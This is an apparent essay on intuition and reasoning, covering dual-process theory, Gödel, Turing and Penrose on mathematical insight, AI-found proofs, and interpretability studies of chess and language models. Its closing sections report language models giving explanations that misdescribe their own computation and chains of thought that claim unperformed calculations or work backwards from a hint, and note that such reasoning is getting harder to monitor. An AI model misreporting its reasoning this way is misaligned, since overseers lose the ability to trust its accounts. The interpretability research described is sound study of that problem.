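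De Neys thinks quick logical answers mostly come from practice, though he admits there is little direct evidence for this. An adult knows at once that 3 × 10 is 30, whereas a child may have to add 10 + 10 + 10. They reach the same answer by different processes. The two-response experiments are therefore much stronger evidence against the usual account of how people solve the bat-and-ball problem than against the distinction between two types of process.

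### What starts deliberation?

De Neys's other objection is that the theory doesn't explain how people switch from intuition to deliberation. Suppose deliberation begins when a person's intuitive answer conflicts with the one deliberation would give. To detect the conflict, she would already need the deliberate answer, which on the exclusive theory only deliberation can supply. A third system that compared the two answers would have the same problem. If she deliberated about everything from the start, she would never have to switch, but she would waste effort on easy questions and lose the speed of intuition.

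He proposes that deliberation starts when two intuitions of similar strength compete. If their strengths, I₁ and I₂, each lie between 0 and 1, the person's uncertainty is

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

and she deliberates while U is above some threshold. For example, suppose the threshold is 0.6. If "10 cents" has a strength of 0.9 and "5 cents" a strength of 0.2, U is 0.3 and she answers "10 cents" without further thought. If the strengths are 0.8 and 0.7, U is 0.9, so she deliberates. This may strengthen one intuition or weaken the other, and she stops when U drops below 0.6. A problem that prompts no intuition at all gives a U of 1, so she has to deliberate.

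The formula is a first sketch. De Neys points out that two very weak intuitions, each with a strength of 0.1, also give the maximum uncertainty, although such a conflict may not be worth any effort. He suggests multiplying U by both strengths, which would reduce it to 0.01 here. But that would also reduce U to 0 for a new problem that prompted no intuition, so the person would never start to think about it.

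Evans and Stanovich partly answer the switching problem. They say that people are less likely to reconsider an answer that feels strongly right, and that some people are more inclined than others to check their intuitions. Someone could begin to deliberate because her answer felt doubtful, even with no other answer to compare it with. De Neys would object that this switch is unreliable, since on some tasks people's confidence is unrelated to their accuracy. The objection is correct but only slightly weakens their answer, because most people do fail to reconsider "10 cents" when they should.

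### Features that do not cluster

Other critics reject the division into two types. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in 2009 that the features on the usual lists don't reliably go together, and David Melnikoff and John Bargh made a similar argument in 2018. For example, an experienced driver may change gear intentionally but with hardly any effort or attention. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer pointed out that six pairs of features, such as fast or slow and conscious or unconscious, allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, but only two would occur if the features always went together.

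Evans and Stanovich answer that no particular theory requires all the listed features to occur together, and that a single feature is enough to divide processes into two types. Mugg (2015), in *How Many Minds Do We Need?*, argues that theorists must either give up the long lists of features, and lose explanatory power, or deal with all the exceptions. The lists made the theory seem to explain a great deal, because a psychologist who learned that a process was fast could infer that it was also automatic and associative. Mugg compares the mind to a mixing board with a separate control for each feature, so that one reasoning system can be, for example, unconscious but controlled.

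Demand on working memory also may not divide processes as neatly as Evans and Stanovich need. Trafford and Tillas (2015), in *Intuition and Reason*, describe how the psychologist Magda Osman reinterpreted some of De Neys's early experiments. De Neys had asked people to choose cards to test a rule. Problems about social regulations are usually easier than abstract ones, and psychologists had explained this by saying that Type 1 processes solve the social ones. But an extra memory task reduced accuracy on both. People also took about 47 seconds to give the wrong answer about Linda the bank teller, which is very long for an automatic process, and 57 seconds to give the right one. Osman concluded that there is a single kind of process, which gives accurate answers to easy problems and inaccurate answers to hard ones.

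A defender could reply that people thought of a wrong answer in the first second or two and spent the rest of the time finding reasons for it. That may be true, but then total response times are poor evidence for either side. The critics seem to be right about the long lists, and this matters when assessing an intuition. The speed of a nurse's judgement, for example, doesn't show how far she could explain it or how often such judgements are right.

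### Shared rules and adjustable settings

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer also argue that intuitive and deliberate judgements both follow rules, and that a single theory can therefore explain them. Part of the dispute concerns belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. Evans, Barston and Pollard asked people whether the conclusions of various arguments followed from the premises. One invalid argument went from "nothing addictive is cheap" and "some cigarettes are cheap" to "some addictive things are not cigarettes". The percentages of people who accepted each sort of argument were:

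| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

Both logic and belief clearly affected the answers. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer see this as a conflict between two rules, which need not come from two kinds of process. Evans and Stanovich agree that the table alone can't show whether there are two kinds. They rely more on the finding that time pressure or a memory load makes people less logical and more influenced by belief. They argue that if these conditions only made the task harder, people might have guessed at random. But a single system might also fall back on an easier rule when it has no time for a harder one. Evans and Stanovich mention this reply but reject it, partly because brain imaging and intelligence tests also separate the two sorts of answer.

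Evans and Stanovich have a better response to the claim about rules. Two mechanisms can both follow rules and still be different mechanisms, just as a calculator and a washing machine both run programs. As with the Dreyfus brothers' argument about expertise, much depends on what "rule" means. If it means any exact instruction, Evans and Stanovich accept that Type 1 processes follow rules, and they know of no dual-process theorist who disagrees. So even if there are two types, neither needs to be a faculty that grasps truths without computation.

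Another one-process theory attributes the difference between fast and slow thinking to a change in settings. In a commentary on De Neys's article, Senne Braem and colleagues describe models in which a person gathers evidence for each option until the total for one reaches a boundary. Someone choosing between a plane and a train may pick the plane from habit if her boundary is low. If she senses a conflict and raises the boundary, she deliberates longer, and her concern for the environment has time to affect the choice. The process is the same in both cases. Purcell (2025) turned the assumptions of dual-system theories into six computational models, and the preliminary results also suggest that intuitive and deliberate reasoning may rely on similar processes.

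These models fit choices between given options better than they fit the bat-and-ball problem. A person who has thought only of "10 cents" won't reach "5 cents" just by waiting for more evidence. She has to think of another answer and test it. Braem and colleagues partly allow for this by suggesting that a person may also redirect her attention or break a problem into smaller ones.

### Reasoning as intuition about reasons

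Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, in work from 2011 onwards, treat reasoning as a special use of intuition. On their theory, people have many unconscious mechanisms for drawing conclusions, and one of these deals with reasons. Someone who works out that a 10-cent ball would make the total $1.20 intuitively recognises this as a reason to reject "10 cents". She is aware of the reason but not of the process that made it seem a good one. Mercier and Sperber also think that reasoning evolved mainly for argument, to help people persuade others and assess what others told them.

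If so, people who reason alone should often look for support for what they already think. In a commentary published with De Neys's article, Jonathan Baron describes an experiment that fits this. People judged arguments within ten seconds and then again after deliberating, and many became more confident without changing a wrong answer. But Evans and Stanovich also accept that people use deliberation to defend their first answers, so this result doesn't decide between one kind of thinking and two.

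In Mercier and Sperber's psychological account, people take the step from premises to conclusion that Lewis Carroll's tortoise refused to take because the reason simply seems sufficient to them. A reason can seem sufficient without being good, so Paul Boghossian's question about what justifies such a step remains open.

Baron describes longer deliberation in a similar way. A couple buying a house may spend weeks finding possibilities, looking for evidence about each, and deciding whether to continue. Each step, including the judgement that they have looked long enough, may draw on intuition. A more radical proposal is that System 2 is only a "virtual" system, a series of activities that System 1 produces with help from language and working memory.

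### Is "intuition" only a label?

Rafael Harth reaches a still stronger conclusion in his LessWrong post *Intuition*, the source of the earlier examples of the thrown ball and 8 × 5. He adds the case of someone who feels at once that a mathematical conjecture is true and finds a short proof two minutes later. The proof can't have caused the feeling, but when asked why the conjecture is true, the person will now cite the proof instead of intuition. Harth infers that people use the word "intuition" when they can't explain a result afterwards, regardless of how they reached it. In his view there is only one mode of thinking, and nearly all its steps are hidden, even when the person can later explain the result.

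He uses "primitives" to mean computations that a brain can run without the person's involvement. Most people have one for 8 × 5, and a chess professional has many for judging positions. Someone who lacks a primitive for a harder sum has to combine several simpler ones. A reader replies that it is more remarkable that we can observe any of our thoughts than that we can't observe all of them, since a calculator can do arithmetic without being able to explain its answers.

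In the example of the proof, the person's reason for believing the conjecture has changed, but her first judgement still arrived without conscious reasoning. The example therefore doesn't establish that intuition is only a label. Similarly, interviewers helped the neonatal nurses to name the signs, but this didn't change how the nurses had made their judgements, so it would be odd to say that those judgements stopped being intuitions. Harth has a stronger argument when he says that the steps of explicit reasoning are themselves mostly opaque. But two different mechanisms could both be hidden, so this doesn't prove that there is only one mode of thinking.

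If Harth, Baron, and Mercier and Sperber are right about the steps, explicit reasoning is made of intuitions, so intuition can't be its opposite. A woman who multiplies 17 by 24 in her head may have no idea how "68" came to her as the answer to 17 × 4. But she can hold 340 (17 × 20) and 68 in mind, add them, and recheck each product if the total looks wrong. Someone who feels that the answer is about 400 has no intermediate results to check. Evans and Stanovich could accept all of this, since holding such results requires working memory. They would call the woman's way of working a second type of process, whereas their critics would call it an organised use of the first.

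A chain of reasoning steps is not necessarily more reliable than a single intuition. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, and mistakes in different steps are independent, the chain will be free of mistakes only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). An intuition that is right 70% of the time could well do better, unless the reasoner checks her steps and corrects the mistakes.

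## Whether mathematical intuition can be computed

Checking goes further in mathematics than almost anywhere else, because a machine can confirm every step of a fully written-out proof. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, wanted to know how much intuition mathematicians would still need if all their proofs could be checked this way. In section 11 of *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), he describes mathematical reasoning as a combination of two faculties, intuition and ingenuity. Intuition makes "spontaneous judgments which are not the result of conscious trains of reasoning", a description that also fits the intuitions of nurses and Go players. He says these judgments are often but not always correct. He declines to explain intuition any further, so his word "faculty" doesn't commit him to the separate-faculty view.

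Ingenuity helps intuition by arranging propositions or drawings so that nobody could seriously doubt the intuitive steps that remain. For example, someone may judge at once that every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way. A detailed proof of this also relies on intuitive judgements, but they are less open to criticism than the original one.

A formal logic further reduces the need for intuition by fixing the axioms and rules of inference in advance. Ingenuity then means choosing which permitted steps to take. In principle, mathematicians could do without ingenuity too, since a machine can list every proof the rules allow until it reaches one that ends in the right theorem. Turing wrote that in this way "ingenuity is replaced by patience". Some mathematicians had hoped to replace every intuitive judgement with a finite set of rules, but Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that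 no such set could be complete.

### Gödel's theorem

Let F be any formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a machine can check. Suppose that F is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation.

1. Give each symbol of F a code, and turn each formula into a single number. If a formula has three symbols with the codes 1, 3 and 2, its number is 2¹ × 3³ × 5² = 1,350. Since 1,350 breaks down into primes in only one way, anyone can recover the symbols from it.
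2. A proof is a series of formulas, so it has a number too. "This formula has a proof in F" then becomes a statement about whether a number of a certain kind exists, which F can express.
3. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that is true if and only if F has no proof of G.
4. Suppose F proved G. F could confirm by calculation that this proof exists, and would therefore also prove the negation of G. But F is consistent, so F doesn't prove G.
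5. It follows that G is true, since G is true if F has no proof of it.

F therefore leaves at least one arithmetical truth unproved. Gödel's second theorem is that F can't prove its own consistency either. F can reproduce the reasoning above as far as "if F is consistent, then G". If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which step 4 rules out.

### Turing's hierarchy of logics

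An obvious remedy is to add G to the axioms. Turing does this to a logic L to form a stronger logic, L₁. L₁ also has an unprovable truth, so he forms L₂, and so on. He then combines all these logics into one, L_ω, which is also incomplete, so he continues from there. He numbers the logics with ordinals, which extend the counting order beyond the whole numbers.

Turing wanted a system that would show clearly which steps were mechanical and which needed intuition. In his hierarchy, a machine can do every step except recognising that a formula stands for an ordinal, which needs intuition.

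Turing partly succeeded. His result covers statements that every whole number has some property, where a machine can check the property for any particular number. Every true statement of this kind has a proof in the hierarchy, at most one step past L_ω. But this is of limited use because the proofs can be circular. For example, one can write a formula that stands for an ordinal only if Fermat's Last Theorem is true, and use it to "prove" the theorem. As Turing points out, anyone who accepts that the formula stands for an ordinal has already assumed the theorem. No single machine can recognise all the formulas that stand for ordinals, so some intuition is still needed, and a single intuitive step can be as hard as the original problem.

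### Gödel's disjunction

In a lecture in 1951, Gödel concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. The problems he meant are Diophantine, which means that they concern whole-number solutions to equations. Sieg (2006), in *On mind & Turing's machines*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a machine could list all the axioms that are evident to the human mind, and that people reason from them by mechanical rules.
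2. Everything that people can prove would then belong to a single formal system.
3. If this system is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so people can't prove it either.
4. The statement that the system is consistent corresponds to a Diophantine problem, which people could therefore never solve.

Gödel believed that the mind surpasses machines because he agreed with the mathematician David Hilbert that people can eventually answer every precise mathematical question. He also thought that the brain works much like a digital computer, and inferred that the mind is more than the brain. Sieg points out that this inference needs three further assumptions: that people can solve every Diophantine problem, that the brain is a finite machine, and that every finite machine is equivalent to one of Turing's. Gödel's theorem doesn't establish any of them. A defender of the hidden-computation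 view can accept that people can't solve some problems.

Gödel held a strong version of the view that intuition is a separate faculty. He claimed that we have something like a perception of the objects of set theory, since the axioms "force themselves upon us as being true" (quoted in Beccuti 2024, *Gödel and Turing on Mathematical Intuition*).

### Turing's "philosophical error"

In 1936 Turing analysed what a person can do when calculating by fixed rules, and assumed that only a finite number of states of mind matter. Gödel took this as an argument that the mind can't go beyond mechanical procedures. In a note published in 1972, he called that argument a philosophical error because the mind constantly develops. He reasoned that a mathematician has a finite number of states of mind at any one time, but that the number might grow without limit as she understands abstract ideas better. His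 example was set theorists formulating stronger and stronger axioms about infinite sets.

Chen (2022), in *Intuition and Ingenuity*, replies that Turing made no such error. Turing never denied that there could be infinitely many states of mind. He said that some of them would be so alike that a person would confuse them, and that the person could write down more symbols instead of using more complicated states. The logician Hao Wang raised a different objection, that the mind might develop from stage to stage in a computable way, so that one program could imitate all the stages.

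Wang's objection seems right. A chess program that stores every game it plays and can always get more memory also has no fixed limit on its number of states. Gödel needed a kind of growth that no program could produce, an idea the logician Stephen Kleene called "pie in the sky". Gödel admitted that nobody yet understood the process in set theory well enough to turn it into a well-defined procedure.

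### The Lucas and Penrose argument

The philosopher John Lucas and later the physicist Roger Penrose tried to show that the mind surpasses machines without assuming that people can solve every problem. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a mathematician is equivalent to a machine, so that the arithmetical statements she can establish are exactly the theorems of some formal system F.
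2. She can know that F is consistent.
3. She can follow Gödel's proof, so she knows that if F is consistent, its sentence G is true.
4. So she can establish G.
5. If F is consistent, it can't prove G.
6. So she can establish something that F can't prove, which contradicts the first premise. Since F could have been any system, no machine is equivalent to her.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, Penrose concludes that the brain must carry out physical operations that no machine can compute. He and Gödel therefore disagree about the brain, although both think mathematical insight goes beyond computation.

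The third and fifth premises are sound, but the third gives the mathematician no advantage over F, because F can also prove that if F is consistent, G is true. The argument depends on whether she can know that F is consistent. If she is equivalent to F and F is consistent, Gödel's second theorem implies that she can't establish that consistency. Someone who thinks she is a machine therefore has a good reason to reject the second premise, and Lucas and Penrose can't assume it without argument.

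The mathematician might answer that she just sees that her principles are consistent, but people have been wrong about this. The naive comprehension axiom looked obvious enough for the logician Gottlob Frege to build a version of it into his foundations for arithmetic. In 1902, Bertrand Russell wrote to him to point out that it led to a contradiction. Even if the mathematician's principles are consistent, she may not know which formal system F she is equivalent to. A full description of F might run to billions of symbols, and she would have to understand it before she could judge whether F was consistent.

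Gödel was more careful than Lucas and Penrose. In a passage from his 1951 lecture that Beccuti quotes, he says that nobody can consistently set out a system of axioms and rules, perceive with certainty that they are all correct, and also believe that they contain all of mathematics. So a mathematician could be equivalent to a particular system without knowing it, but she couldn't both know that she was equivalent to it and be certain that it was correct.

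Penrose replies that human error is irrelevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he bases this on Platonism, the view that mathematical objects exist independently of us. But even if they do, we may not perceive them reliably enough to know that our reasoning is consistent. Penrose has to assume that we have a special power of insight, so his argument is weak evidence that we do.

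Uncomputable operations in the brain might not solve the problem either. Turing imagined an "oracle", a device that answers a kind of question no machine can answer in general, and showed that a machine connected to one is still incomplete in the same way. If the mathematician could also see that this combined system was consistent, the argument would imply that she surpassed it too. Penrose has pointed this out himself.

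### Machines that make mistakes

Turing replied in a 1947 talk that critics were holding machines to an unfair standard. He said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." A machine that must never give a wrong answer has to leave some questions unanswered, but human mathematicians make blunders when they try out new methods.

For example, suppose a machine starts with the system F and adds the sentence G as a new axiom because F has not yet produced a contradiction. It then accepts G, as the mathematician does in the fourth step of the argument. The machine could be wrong, since a contradiction could still turn up, but so could the mathematician. Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, not how often a fallible machine can be right.

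This answers the objection, but it doesn't show that a machine could do mathematics as well as people, which Turing knew needed separate work. In a 1948 report he wrote that intelligence requires "initiative" as well as discipline, and suggested that machines might acquire it through training, including the training of networks of simple components. By then, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he seemed to think that the mind carries out a computable process even when it isn't following any conscious rule or plan, a position close to the hidden-computation view.

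### VP ≠ VNP

Turing's proof-searching machine would eventually find a proof of any theorem its rules allow, but it would take far too long, because an alphabet of 50 characters allows about 10^1,699 different texts of 1,000 characters. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) recounts that Gödel raised this issue in a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann. Gödel wrote that if a machine could find a proof of length n in about n or n² steps, mathematicians could leave their thinking about yes-or-no questions entirely to machines.

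His question anticipated the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group means looking at only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying all the possible groups.

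The problem is still open, but in November 2026 AI models solved an algebraic counterpart, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had posed in the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables give many more terms, but the permanent is always the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. A computer can find the determinant quickly. Valiant conjectured that no combination of additions and multiplications gives the permanent comparably quickly. This conjecture is written VP ≠ VNP, where VP is roughly the class of formulas that are quick to calculate and VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent.

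Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes proofs that Anthropic and then OpenAI released on the same day. A method counts as quick if it takes at most about nᵏ operations for a table with n rows, where k is a fixed number. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least 2 to the power of c(log n)^(4/3) operations, for some constant c, which equals n to the power of c(log n)^(1/3). That last exponent, c(log n)^(1/3), grows with n and eventually exceeds any fixed k. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

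Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026) reports that a research version of Anthropic's model Claude discovered the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and translated the proof into about 73,000 lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the proof splits the problem into two cases and handles one of them by diagonalization. Diagonalization shows that a list is incomplete by constructing something that differs from the first item in the first place, from the second item in the second place, and so on. Turing used it in 1936 to show that some numbers are uncomputable, and Gödel's sentence G comes from a similar construction.

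### What the proofs show about insight

To find the proof, Claude had to pick out promising steps from an enormous number of useless ones, and it did this on digital computers. Mathematicians can therefore no longer argue that research at this level requires insight that no machine can compute. The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude agents produced in 11 days is weaker evidence, because people had already proved the theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician with a five-year grant for the same task thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

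A follower of Penrose could reply that Claude learned from human mathematics, which may itself have depended on uncomputable insight, and that people chose the problem. In 1939 Turing left out of his account the faculty he called most important, which distinguishes interesting topics from others. This reply is fair, but anyone who makes it concedes that a computer can now build on the work of human mathematicians and make major discoveries, and has given no evidence that the earlier insights were uncomputable.

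AI models still fail at most of the open problems people give them. In October 2026, OpenAI released manuscripts solving 372 major problems, but according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), these were less than 10% of the problems OpenAI's model attempted. Mathematicians hadn't solved the remaining problems either, so the failures aren't evidence of an ability that only people have. Fortnow expects no proof about P versus NP in his lifetime "by man or machine". He thinks mathematicians lack the necessary techniques, which doesn't mean that no machine could find them. Aaronson thinks a proof might come soon, though he doesn't claim to know.

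Fortnow and Aaronson both believe that P ≠ NP, though neither can prove it. Fortnow says it just doesn't seem possible to find a needle quickly in a mostly unstructured haystack. Aaronson lowered his confidence from 97% to 95% after AI models refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a related conjecture that many other results relied on. He raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. So people can revise their mathematical intuitions in response to evidence even when nobody can yet check them.

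None of this settles Lucas and Penrose's argument in principle. Their claim is about a sentence that a given formal system can't prove, and every proof that Lean accepts is a proof within a formal system. If that system is consistent, machines will never prove its Gödel sentence in Lean, however many other theorems they prove. A language model could write that the sentence is true, but it might be repeating a textbook or assuming that the system is consistent without being able to prove it. The same doubt applies to people. The argument in principle still depends on whether anyone can know that their own reasoning is consistent.

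### Proofs that few people follow up

In July 2026 the AI model Fable helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial functions have polynomial inverses. The mathematician Terence Tao said the counterexample looked like a "massive miracle", and wrote an explanation to help other mathematicians understand it. Chuma and colleagues report his broader observation that results of this kind lead to little further work. The people who prompted the AI often can't answer questions about the result or give talks on it. Fewer seminars and collaborations follow, few newcomers join the field, and researchers keep promising ideas to themselves for fear that someone else will develop them first.

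There are exceptions. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs soon after OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis. OpenAI also arranged to study its proof with three leading theorists. The problem was famous, so the proof may have attracted more attention than most AI results will.

Tao's observation is about whether people understand a proof, so it doesn't count against the claim that intuition is computed. A computer could find a proof by a process quite like human intuition without giving anyone else that intuition. People can also check a human proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that as a graduate student in 1985 he spent many hours checking every step of a difficult proof by Johan Håstad. When his adviser asked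 for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing". He only really understood the result years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof.

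## Judgements that neural networks make and cannot explain

Fortnow could check every line of Håstad's proof without understanding why it worked. Similarly, engineers can print every multiplication that led to a neural network's answer and still not know why the network gave it, and the network's own output usually doesn't explain it either.

### From input to judgement

Current language models and several strong chess networks share a design called the transformer. In one forward pass (one run from input to output), a transformer first turns each token into a long list of numbers. In some chess networks, each of the 64 squares is a token. Each layer then revises the numbers in two steps. One step, called attention, moves information between tokens, and the other works on each token separately. The last layer converts the result into scores, such as a probability for every possible next word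 or every legal move.

Researchers call the numbers in between activations. They are the hidden state of the pass.

A chess network outputs only scores, so it can't explain its choice. A language model can write an explanation, but if it answers first, it computes the explanation in later forward passes. Attention lets those passes use some of the earlier activations, so the explanation could be accurate. But the model can also produce a plausible explanation from only the question and its answer, as a stranger could.

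### Chess without search

The best chess programs had long relied on searching through possible continuations. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play without search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish, a leading engine that searches, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position, which gave them about 15.3 billion examples. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's estimates. Their program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without working through the opponent's replies.

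The program reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each of which required the whole series of moves. Memorization can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training.

The program did have some help. When the network rated all of its top five moves above 99%, it sometimes wandered between different ways of winning and never finished the game, so in these positions Stockfish chose among the five. The program was also much weaker against other programs than against people. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament whose ratings are not comparable with the 2895:

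| | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Their network, without search | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero's move-scoring network, without search | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero with search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish with 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100% |

Search therefore still added a great deal. Even so, Ruoss and colleagues conclude that people should see large transformers as a way to approximate algorithms and not as "mere" statistical pattern recognisers. Their results don't quite establish this, since playing strength alone doesn't show what happens inside a network. They did find that smaller networks with 16 layers solved 81% of puzzles, compared with 55% for networks with the same number of weights in 2 layers. Extra layers allow more consecutive steps, but identifying those steps would require looking inside the network.

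### Look-ahead inside a single pass

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined Leela's move-scoring network. They ran it without search, so it chose each move in a single pass, and picked about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker version did not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. A network that had only learned that knight sacrifices tend to work in such positions would have no special use for the square h4.

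To test whether the network used such squares, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the activations for one square from the changed run into the original run. When they did this partway through the network for the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example, counting each player's turn as a move), the odds of the right move fell on average by an amount that would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. For whichever other square mattered most, leaving out the changed square and the square of the first move, the average drop was equivalent to going from 50% to about 37%.

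They also found a part of the network that often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. This part uses 4,096 numbers to control the flow of information between squares, and setting just the one that links those two squares to zero typically did more damage than setting all the others to zero. They then trained a simple program to read the destination of the third move from Leela's activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when it used the activations of an untrained copy.

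The puzzles probably required look-ahead, so the results don't show how often Leela uses it in ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found faint traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh. When he disturbed the squares involved in one good line, the network often switched to another, which suggests it had considered both.

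The network's whole pass is pattern recognition in the broad sense that a position goes in and a move comes out, and Herbert Simon's account of intuition was about as broad. But "mere pattern recognition" is a poor description, because "mere" suggests that the answer depends only on what the present position looks like. In the puzzles Jenner and colleagues studied, the answer depended on information about a move that nobody had yet played. So a judgement that arrives all at once can still have steps behind it, and those steps can even resemble the steps of deliberate calculation.

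Look-ahead doesn't always decide which move the chess network Leela plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer preferred the winning move but the final output was a different move. In some of these, the winning move was an immediate checkmate. The look-ahead seemed to work normally, and a program could still read the third move from the activations with up to 79% accuracy. But the last layers favoured safe moves, and 87% of the winning lines involved a sacrifice. When the researchers made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

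Someone who found only the look-ahead would therefore have wrongly predicted the network's move. A wrong answer also needn't come from a lack of insight, since in these puzzles the network had found the right answer but a general bias towards caution overrode it.

Hidden search also occurs outside chess. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) describes a model that solves problems about routes through a set of linked points. It passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly, without writing out any steps. The activations record which points the model has reached, and it can follow several links in parallel, so it sometimes finishes faster than a search that takes one link at a time.

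### A sum and a diagnosis

Language models can explain themselves, so researchers can compare a model's explanation with its computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made this comparison for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. They built a replacement network that imitates the model using "features", units that often respond to one recognisable concept each. They traced how the features influenced each other, then checked the results by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

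"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude computed 36 + 59 by two routes in parallel. One made a rough estimate, adding something near 36 to something near 60, and arrived at about 92. The other used only the last digits and found that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

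This is how children learn to add at school, and it does give 95, but it is mostly false as a report of what Claude did. Claude described the role of the last digits correctly, but it left out the rough estimate and mentioned a carried 1 that the researchers did not find. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but learned to do sums directly, by whatever method reduced its errors. Nothing in training forced the explanations to match the method. The shoppers who praised the quality of identical stockings may have made a similar mistake.

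The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that didn't ask for a sum. One example was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The journal began around 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature controls the last digit.

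Other models add differently. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark, finds that three models represent numbers along a spiral. It proposes that they add by rotating these representations, much as one can add hours by moving the hand of a clock.

A model's explanation can also be right. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in her upper right abdomen, a headache, nausea and high blood pressure. Claude had to name one more symptom to ask about. It chose disturbed vision, and then gave pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, as its reason. Features for pre-eclampsia were active when it made the choice, even though the description never mentioned the condition. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude asked about loss of appetite instead, which would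 fit a disease of the bile ducts. This suggests that the reason it gave was true.

Both explanations sound equally reasonable, so a reader who saw only the text couldn't tell that only one was accurate. But the method gave the researchers a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small part of the computation. They can therefore be more confident about the routes they found than about the absence of others.

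### How faithful is a chain of thought?

An explanation written after an answer can't have helped produce it. A chain of thought, the intermediate steps a language model writes before its answer, can help because each word becomes part of the input to later passes through the network. For example, a model working out 17 × 24 can write down 340 and 68, then add them. A single pass has a fixed number of layers, so the model may be unable to solve a long enough problem without writing intermediate steps.

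A chain of thought can contain useful steps and still omit what decided the answer. Researchers call it faithful if it reports the reasons that led to the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a way to test this by comparing the written steps with the model's internal features.

When Claude worked on a problem that required the square root of 0.64, its features included one for the square root of 64, an intermediate step that it also wrote down, so its chain of thought was faithful. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, which the model can't easily calculate, it sometimes wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no sign that it had. When they gave it a hard problem with an incorrect hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and chose steps that would lead there.

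These examples show that faithful and unfaithful reasoning both occur, but there are too few to show how often each occurs. Anthropic also warns that researchers needed a few hours to trace even a short prompt, whereas the chains of thought of modern models can be thousands of words long.

Newer models may depend less on written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He adds that, according to OpenAI, the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can do more within a single pass has less need to write down its steps, so readers may learn less from its text about how it reached its answer.

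### Can models detect their own states?

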